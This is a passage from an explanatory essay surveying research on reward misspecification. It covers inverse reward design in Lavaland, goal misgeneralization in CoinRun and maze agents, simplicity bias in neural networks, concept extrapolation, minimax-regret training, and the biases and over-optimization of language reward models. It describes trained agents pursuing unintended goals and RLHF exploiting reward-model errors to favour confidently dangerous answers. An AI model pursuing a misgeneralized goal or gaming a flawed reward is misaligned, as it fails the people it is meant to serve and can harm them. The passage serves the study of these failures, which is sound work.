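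The measure is incomplete because it records only whether Rob entered lava. A robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how often Rob reached the target or how much longer its routes were, so the effect of its caution on performance is unknown.

The random proxies in the first two conditions are also a poor test of the assumption about designers, because nobody chose them for how well they worked on the training map. These conditions do test whether Rob can identify which weights the training map did not determine, and whether cautious planning then keeps it away from lava.

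### Avoiding a hazard that has no feature

The raw-observations condition is the most interesting because Rob had no lava indicator. Lava was a latent hazard, a danger that has no feature of its own and shows only indirectly in sensor readings. Each cell's reading consisted of 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution specific to its terrain. The researchers fitted a linear function to 1,000 example cells of grass, dirt and target, and it gave them roughly the intended values of −0.2, +0.1 and +1. The examples contained no lava, so the value the function gave to lava was arbitrary.

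A smaller example shows how Rob can still avoid the lava. Suppose Rob measures each cell's brightness, greenness and heat. Grass, dirt and target cells differ in brightness and greenness, but all have a heat of 0. Lava has a heat of 5. The heat weight makes no difference on the training map, so it is unidentified, just as the lava weight was. If the prior makes every heat weight from −1 to 1 equally likely, the heat of a lava cell could be worth anything from −5 to +5. The lowest value in 50 samples will be about −4.8 on average, so Rob will go round the lava.

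With 50 numbers and only three familiar terrains, many combinations of the numbers hardly affect the inferred reward in training. Each one works like heat in the example. If a new terrain such as lava is unusual in any of these combinations, the sampled rewards will assign it different values. The planner will use the lowest one, so Rob doesn't need to know what lava is.

But this only works if lava looks unusual. Suppose the 50 numbers for lava are exactly halfway between those for dirt and those for the target. Any linear reward that gives dirt 0.1 and the target 1 must then give lava 0.55. Even the worst case among the sampled rewards is therefore 0.55, so Rob will prefer lava to dirt. Drawing more samples would not help, because all of Rob's candidate rewards are linear.

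In the classifier condition, the classifier had no label for lava, so it had to call each lava cell grass, dirt or target. A literal robot goes wrong if even one lava cell is labeled as the target. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier independently labels each one as the target a third of the time, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%.

Inverse reward design did worse here because the inference problem was harder. Alice's proxy applied to labels, and a label is not a linear function of the 50 raw numbers. Rob had to find a linear reward on those numbers that would reproduce behaviour planned with the labels, and work out which parts of that reward were uncertain. Finding the reward was much easier when the proxy was already a linear function of the raw numbers.

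### What the candidate rewards leave out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that linear rewards were a serious limitation. They noted that if terrain were encoded as colour, the robot's candidate reward functions would be unlikely to include anything close to the true one. Lavaland's own colours would mislead the robot. Its targets are yellow, its grass is green and its lava is red. Pure yellow on a screen is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue, and the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, then red must be worth 1.2. The robot would conclude from the safe terrains alone that lava is better than the target.

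In this case the evidence does determine a value for lava, but the value is wrong. The calculation assumed *realizability*, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A prior that includes only linear functions of colour gives zero probability to the reward Alice wanted, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability above zero.

Caution also has a drawback even when the candidates include the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* points out that a planner that avoids lava because its value is uncertain will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Under a symmetric prior, Rob has the same information about both. The paper predicts that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this.

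Another limit is that the model of designer error treats mistakes as independent, though the authors note that they may be systematic. Someone who forgets about lava on one map will probably forget it on the next, so ten proxies from the same person may be little better than one.

A third NIPS reviewer asked whether the method could work without its maximum-entropy assumption, which describes how Rob chooses routes. A different assumption could change what Rob infers about grass but would not change what he infers about lava, because every possible route on a lava-free map has a lava total of zero.

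### Attempts to scale it up

The remaining reviewer recommended the paper but called its tests toy problems and wanted a real task with a reward from a real person. Researchers have since run some tests of this kind, though mostly in small environments.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate proxy for each training environment, which is easier than writing one reward that works everywhere, and combines the proxies into one posterior. Hadfield-Menell describes a study in which people saw five environments and wrote rewards to reproduce the behaviour they were shown. The researchers then tested the results in 100 new environments. The robot planned with the posterior's average reward, which removes the caution that kept Rob out of lava. The study therefore measures how well the method combines people's proxies, but not how it handles hazards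 they forgot.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method by asking the designer questions. It also notes that the candidates for the true reward can differ from the proxies a designer can write, so Rob could consider features that were never available to Alice. A later project, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, combines questions with cautious planning, but is still set in a gridworld.

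In a comment on Armstrong's (2021) *Immobile AI makes a move*, the researcher Rohin Shah wrote that at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had tried to scale up inverse reward design, but that it "proved challenging to get working". He did not explain what went wrong. The original inverse reward design paper had already identified one obstacle, the need to solve planning problems repeatedly during inference. Armstrong's proposal was to train an agent that could not move or turn its head. The agent would learn to push black cubes towards the bottom right of its view with a laser, and the researchers would then let it walk around. It could go back to its original position and continue the job, or it could turn its head so that a cube seemed to move the right way. Both behaviours fit its training. Another commenter, Adam Gleave, noted that any Bayesian method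 with an explicit distribution over rewards should have the same advantage on this problem as inverse reward design, including methods that learn from demonstrations or comparisons.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested such a method on a simulated ground robot in a three-dimensional village. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. The robot then had to cross areas with mud. The researchers compared a standard method, which fits a single set of weights to the demonstrations, with a Bayesian method using two different priors, and ran each version five times in each of three scenarios.

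| Method | Weight on mud | Time in mud, scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fitted reward | 0 | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −0.69 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, informed prior | −1.25 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The standard method started with a weight of 0 on mud, and no demonstration changed it. The method learned a weight of −0.30 for grass, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian robots did much better, although avoiding mud made their routes over 60% longer in the second scenario. In the third, the flat-prior robot avoided mud and still took a slightly shorter route than the standard robot.

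Ellis and colleagues attribute this to the high uncertainty about mud, but a different explanation seems likely based on their own numbers. Their rule scores the uncertainty of each weight from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.99, the robot uses the lowest allowed weight, which was −2. Otherwise it uses the average. Mud scored 0.981 with the flat prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so both robots used the average weight.

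That average came mostly from the prior. The allowed weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5. The flat prior also excluded rewards that gave all three terrains the same weight, which lowered the average for mud once the robot was sure that asphalt was worth 1. Switching to the informed prior lowered mud's average weight from −0.69 to −1.25 and cut the time in mud in the first scenario from 21% to 6%, although both robots learned from the same demonstrations.

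The cautious rule would also have been sensitive to its threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the flat-prior robot would have given mud and grass the same weight, −2, and had no preference between them. The robot also had an accurate label for every terrain, including mud. The researchers left working from raw sensor data, where mud would be a latent hazard, to future work.

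## CoinRun: a trained agent whose goal the data left open

The robots in Lavaland kept a set of possible rewards and could check where those rewards differed, but most trained agents have no such set. In reinforcement learning, developers give a neural network points for good behaviour and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it scores well. This produces a single policy, or way of choosing actions. If two goals earn the same points in training but call for different actions in a new situation, the policy will still choose an action, and the developers get no warning that the training data fit both goals.

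### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

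The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as dying or getting stuck. It also differs from the failures in Lavaland, where the designer's proxy reward was flawed, because the designers here wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that.

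The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted the training levels equally well. A Bayesian learner that considered only these two goals would have finished training with the same odds it started with, like the delivery robot with its ice weight. The network had no explicit odds, so its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some of the functions that fit its data, determined which goal it learned.

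When the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in testing, and larger percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to find them anywhere.

Other games needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent improved as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked in training.

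### Working out which goal the agent learned

"Go right" is a guess about what the agent learned. It might instead have learned to go to the tall wall at the end, and its behavior would have looked the same in every level so far. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran straight through it every time.

The training method also produces a *critic*, a second output that predicts how many points the agent will get from its current position. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference to the prediction. So the policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, although both had the same training data and shared most of their network.

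Inferring a goal from behaviour also requires a prior. The paper's formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, that it was pursuing some goal or that it was following a fixed rule for what to do at each kind of square. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a memorized route that failed when the starting point moved, that probability was 0.07. The researchers gave every square the same prior probability of being the goal and acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

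### Why a network has something like a prior

Before training, a network's parameters are random, and random parameters produce some functions much more often than others. For example, a very small network might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three parameters: a constant and a weight for each input. The network adds the constant to the weights of whichever inputs are 1, then outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each parameter is either +1 or −1, there are eight possible settings. Three of them always output 0 and one always outputs 1. Only 2 of the 16 possible functions are constant, but half of the settings produce one of them, and 10 of the functions never occur.

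Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this on a larger scale. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 units, and it could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. All of the common ones were simple, meaning that a short description could reproduce their list of outputs. The researchers estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

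These frequencies can serve as a prior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tests whether training favors the more frequent functions. The paper sets the likelihood to 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other. The posterior is then the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data.

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the error, rather than by drawing random settings until one fits. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopping each copy when it fitted the training data perfectly. They recorded how each copy labelled a set of new examples and compared the frequency of each labelling with an estimate of its posterior probability. The two were close for handwritten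 digits, pictures of clothes, film reviews and a dataset about the ionosphere, with several types of network and several variants of SGD. They concluded that the network's structure is the main source of its inductive bias, and that the training method makes smaller differences.

A bias towards simplicity can make a network rely on the simplest feature and ignore all the others that would have worked. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data with several features, each enough to give the right answer. The networks did no better than chance when the researchers scrambled the simplest feature, but still classified perfectly when they scrambled all the others.

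This suggests an explanation for CoinRun. An agent can go right by pressing the same button almost all the time and jumping when something is in the way. To get the coin, it has to find a small object on the screen and work out which way to move. But none of these experiments measured how often random parameters produce either policy in CoinRun, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Where the comparison with a prior breaks down

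Valle Pérez and colleagues used an argument from information theory to show that if some of a network's functions are more likely than others, the likely ones will be simple. Their argument doesn't establish that condition, but *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proved it for the perceptron, a network with a single unit.

For larger networks, the bias depends on design choices. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) repeated the experiment with seven inputs and found that the bias depended on the network's depth, the spread of its random parameters and its *activation function*, the rule that each unit applies to its total. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative totals with zero, a single function could account for more than 10% of the samples. With another activation function, the bias disappeared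 as the spread of the parameters grew. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) supports the Bayesian picture, because multiplying a prior by a likelihood closely reproduced the results of SGD. It also found that a wider spread of parameters makes complex functions much more likely.

Designers can therefore change the prior, and sometimes they should. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a program to search for the best activation function for each task. For images, it found functions very close to the standard ones. For tables of data and tasks where networks tend to learn a misleading shortcut, it found functions that favoured more complexity and worked better than the standard ones.

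A designer also can't predict which goal an agent will learn just from knowing that networks prefer simple functions. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that some simple functions are unlikely too, and it can be hard to say which of two features a network will find simpler. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour rather than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

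Brown and Young also found that an agent's training history matters. Each agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second kind. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, many with colours or shapes the agents had never seen. Nothing in training determined which object an agent should choose, but the choices were fairly consistent. When each object was given a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when they played no part in the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences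 considerably, so the first stage acted as part of the prior for the second.

Most of the evidence about simplicity comes from classification, where the data don't depend on what the network does. A game-playing agent's own actions determine what it sees. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the Bayesian theory to this case. The theory uses *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns on average than the best possible policy. After *n* episodes, the posterior favours policies for which

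*n* × regret + λ × log *n*

is low. λ measures complexity. Roughly, it is high if the parameters have to be set very precisely for the policy to work.

Suppose that the λ of "go right" is 10 lower than that of "get the coin", and that "go right" loses 0.5 points in each level where the coin is somewhere other than the right end.

| Training levels with the coin elsewhere | Average regret of going right | Episodes before "get the coin" takes over |
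|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | about 9,100 |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | about 117,000 |
| none | 0 | never |

The values of λ and the points are made up, but they show why a small share of exceptions can be enough and why having none is different. In the last row, more training strengthens the preference for going right, whereas in the ice example the odds between two equally good candidates stayed fixed. The odds change here because a network can approximate each policy with many parameter settings, most of them slightly wrong, and additional data rule out more of the settings near the complex policy than near the simple one.

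Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was, and only later to go straight to it. Regret fell in sudden steps, and estimated complexity rose at the same points, as the theory predicts. The researchers say the exact relationship between their posterior and SGD is still unknown.

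### Generating more than one goal

One response is to recover the alternatives that training discarded, by producing several goals that fit the data and choosing among them. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that most human concepts are collections of features that usually occur together. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and came with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Surgeons later learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police robot using the old definition would arrest them.

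*Model splintering* happens when the world has changed so much that definitions which used to work no longer do. When this happens to a goal or a reward, it is called *value splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as people did when they redefined death as brain death.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to the game with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. It worked as follows.

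1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and recorded which situations earned the reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. ACE used both sets of images to produce two candidate rewards. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
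4. A person looked at an image that scored highly under each candidate and picked the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates, which makes it an expected-value planner with a prior of 50% on each goal. They ran every agent on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right.

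| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, person chooses the goal | 71.70% |

As the first row shows, an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in more than half of the levels because it is often in the way, so a raw score can be misleading. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent did slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and pits. Langosco and colleagues partly controlled for accidental pickups by estimating how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of levels missed the real coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, by that estimate, so the coin may have had a small influence on it.

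ACE clearly changed the agent's goal. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. But it failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it's unclear how many of those failures were due to the levels' difficulty rather than the agent's goal. The ACE agent also had 100,000 steps of extra practice on the new levels, though that is little compared with the original 200 million. The prudent version fits the paper's description of the method as using no new reward information in the new environment, but the best result depended on a person saying which reward was right.

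Two candidates were enough here because the new levels separated only two things, the coin and the end of the level. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong explains why this matters using a hypothetical system that learns to classify images showing either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the system could also use the upper left curve of the top zero or hundreds of other details. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show the system that the top and bottom digits can differ. If it instead saw images with the left and right halves of a digit swapped, it would split the concept differently.

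The same limit applies to CoinRun. All 50 new levels still had a wall at the right-hand end, so they could not distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", the two goals that the policy and its critic had learned. Armstrong says in the interview that no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail, and that researchers will mostly have to find out by experiment. Even with a good set of candidates, there has to be a way to choose among them. The choice could come from a person's answer, as in CoinRun, or from a prior learned from people, as Paul Christiano has proposed.

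### Training where the agent loses most

The other response changes which levels the agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so distinguishing levels have little effect on training when they are rare.

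Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, or at most 0.01 on average across all training mazes. Training is never perfect, so suppose the developers accept any policy within 0.02 of the best average, which includes this mouse's. If 90% of the mazes it meets later have the cheese elsewhere, and it loses 0.8 in each of those by going to the corner, it will lose 0.72 on average.

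The paper's first theorem is that if the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall, then some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal whenever the goals conflict. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out by design.

In *minimax expected regret* training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent tries to make that maximum regret as low as possible. For the mouse that goes to the corner, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret would be at least 0.8. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. Any policy within 0.02 of that loses at most 0.02 in every maze, and therefore at most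 0.02 on average over any mixture of mazes. The second theorem is that a policy close enough to the minimax optimum cannot misgeneralize on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

Using regret rather than reward matters if one maze has no path to the cheese. Every policy scores 0 there, so all policies have the same worst-case reward, and planning on that basis gives no reason to prefer a mouse that finds the cheese in other mazes. The regret in that maze is also 0, because no policy could have done better, so the adversary chooses a different maze.

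Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the agent could learn to look for the dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, which made every key worth collecting, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one from 10% down to 1 in 100,000.

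Ordinary training needed such levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in the first and third mazes, and about 1% in the second. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the first maze, every version of regret-based training succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest version, which could edit existing levels and knew the highest possible score for each, held up well in all three mazes at every share above zero.

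Developers rarely know the highest possible score on a level, so the realistic versions used the best score the agent had achieved there, which can be far too low. If an agent has never opened more than one of three chests, its estimated regret is zero even though it could do much better. With this estimate, the strongest version did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests, because the adversary kept choosing the wrong levels.

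The method also failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary seldom or never came across one. When there were none, it worked only if someone had given the adversary edits that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, such as moving the cheese out of the corner.

Concept extrapolation and minimax regret both need some situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. For concept extrapolation these can be unlabelled, as in the 50 levels that ACE explored. Minimax regret also needs a correct reward for them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that designers may get the reward wrong in these rare cases. If the delivery robot's simulator had included a frozen pond but its reward function had given ice a weight of 0, going round the pond would have counted as regret, and the adversary would have trained the robot to drive across.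 If the simulator had no ice, neither method could have distinguished the goals. The same problem arises for the reward models used to train language models, because people's judgements cover only a small part of what a system might write.

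## Language reward models: what fills the gaps in preference data

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers first *pretrain* it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. They then train it to give good answers. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, they use people's judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which scores the language model's output.

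These judgements cover very little of what a language model can write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones vastly outnumber the tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons in a typical dataset. For nearly all sensible responses, the score depends on how the network generalises from the judgements it was trained on.

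### From comparisons to scores

For each comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual assumption about how people choose is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(the person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Here *r* is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person picks A with probability 73%. This is the exp(β × reward) rule with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

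The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one cookery question would change none of the probabilities, so the comparisons leave one number undetermined for each prompt. That number doesn't affect how a single reward model ranks answers to one question. It matters when researchers combine several models, for example by taking the lowest of five scores, because the lowest score means little if each model has its own zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

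Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that computes a single score, a weighted sum of the network's internal features. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,048 of these features. Training sets the new weights and usually adjusts the rest of the network too.

A network with random parameters would have to learn both the language and what people like from the comparisons. A pretrained network already has features that respond to things like topic and tone, so the comparisons mainly have to determine how much each feature counts. The drawback is that pretraining also acts as part of the prior, influencing how the reward model extends people's judgements to new text.

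Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

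(its original probability) × exp(score / λ).

A smaller λ means harder optimization.

### Equal test scores, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of a reward model's behaviour the preference data does not determine. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained network five times per task on the same human judgements, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models for each size and task.

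One task was to summarize Reddit posts, another was to reply helpfully in a conversation, and a third was to write summaries that agreed with a news article. For the third task, the reward models learned from labelled examples instead of comparisons. In the table, accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response people preferred. The last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16.

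| Task and model size | Test accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Helpful replies, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Helpful replies, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
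| Helpful replies, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the 25 models, so the models scored nearly the same on the usual test. On the news summaries, average accuracy ranged from 86.7% to 91.3% depending on size, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 points. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time.

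Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. The scores are better evidence of a problem. With the largest models, choosing the best of 64 candidate summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 under the reward model used to choose it. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the same summaries an average score of 2.35, so the gain was only about three quarters as large by their scores, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

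Reward models with the same pretraining seed as the chooser scored the summaries at 2.63. Using one of them as a check would have revealed only about half the discrepancy, so some of the models' errors came from pretraining. RLHF made the disagreements worse, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour was weak.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

The pretraining runs in that experiment differed only by chance. Models from different companies also differ in their training text and methods, which can push reward models in a consistent direction. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Meta's Llama.

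In an earlier study, some of the same researchers asked reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

For the new study, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They scored words from a list that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", while *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing,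 both differences reversed.

The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included 5 about communion and none about agency. Communion words also outnumbered agency words for Llama-based models, but by less, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models on which the reward models were built, before and after the companies trained them to follow instructions. They first measured the probability each model gave each word as an answer. They then used the RLHF formula in reverse. If training with a reward multiplies a response's probability by exp(score / λ), then the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities works like a reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted this ratio by the word's probability to exclude words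 that neither model would produce.

"Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens in the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama. "Love" scored second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To test whether more human judgements would close the gap, they trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons, and other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset. In the 77,000-comparison run, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, then levelled off without closing. Across the runs, more comparisons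 left a smaller gap, and mitigating it took about 100,000. The choice of dataset made little difference.

But 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. The researchers also built reward models on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma. The gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow during the 77,000-comparison run, and may have widened. It was still there after 106,000 comparisons. The researchers also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method is designed to preserve the network's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the network's inherited preferences. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to find out.

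These results are strong evidence that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining. They also show that comparisons can weaken an inherited preference, whereas no observation of mud could change the delivery robot's prior on ice. Presumably the comparisons contained at least indirect evidence about agency and communion. But the narrowing gap shows only that the Llama and Gemma models became more alike. There is no agreed right answer to what the greatest thing is, so the experiment cannot show whether they moved closer to what people want. It also cannot detect a bias that Llama, Gemma and Qwen all share.

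The effect of an inherited preference in an unfamiliar, high-stakes situation is much less clear. The prompts asked for one-word answers to abstract questions, and the researchers inferred the effect on a trained assistant from the highest-scoring words. A reward model that scores "Freedom" highly might train an assistant to be less willing to override a confused patient's wishes, or it might make no difference. If it took about 100,000 general comparisons to weaken a preference that ordinary conversations touch on, a preference about a situation that appears in none of them could easily survive training. This is a reasonable inference from the ice example, but nobody has measured it here.

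### Why good test accuracy does not limit the loss

Test accuracy is an average over the responses in the test set, while optimization searches for the responses with the highest scores. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a language model's answers to medical questions is confident and dangerously wrong. The reward model gives these answers a score of 10, although their true reward is −10. It gives all other answers scores close to 0 and ranks them perfectly. About 0.2% of comparisons include a dangerous answer, so test accuracy is about 99.8%.

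Now the developers use RLHF with λ = 1. The formula multiplies the probability of a dangerous answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and leaves the others almost unchanged. Before rescaling, the dangerous answers have a total weight of 0.001 × 22,000 = 22 and the others about 1, so after RLHF, 96% of the model's answers are dangerous.

Making the dangerous answers rarer helps less than one might expect. If they start at one in a million, λ = 1 raises their share to only about 2%, but λ = 0.5 raises it to 99.8%. A test set of 10,000 comparisons would probably include none of them, so the reward model's accuracy on it could be 100%.

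If a response has probability *p* in the test data, an average error of ε still allows an error as large as ε/*p* on that response. When every response has a probability of at least *p*, picking the one with the highest score loses at most ε/*p* compared with picking the truly best one, so a small enough test error guarantees a small loss. In a game with 100 equally common outcomes, an average error of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, some must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, which makes the limit too large to be useful. Fluri and colleagues (2024) analyse this gap between test error and regret in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

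The loss also appears in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues used their smallest reward models to train an assistant and had a much larger reward model score the result. The average score was 1.43 with λ at 0.1, but it fell to 1.03 at 0.05 and −0.35 at 0.025. Only the amount of optimization changed, since the small reward models had the same 66.7% test accuracy throughout.

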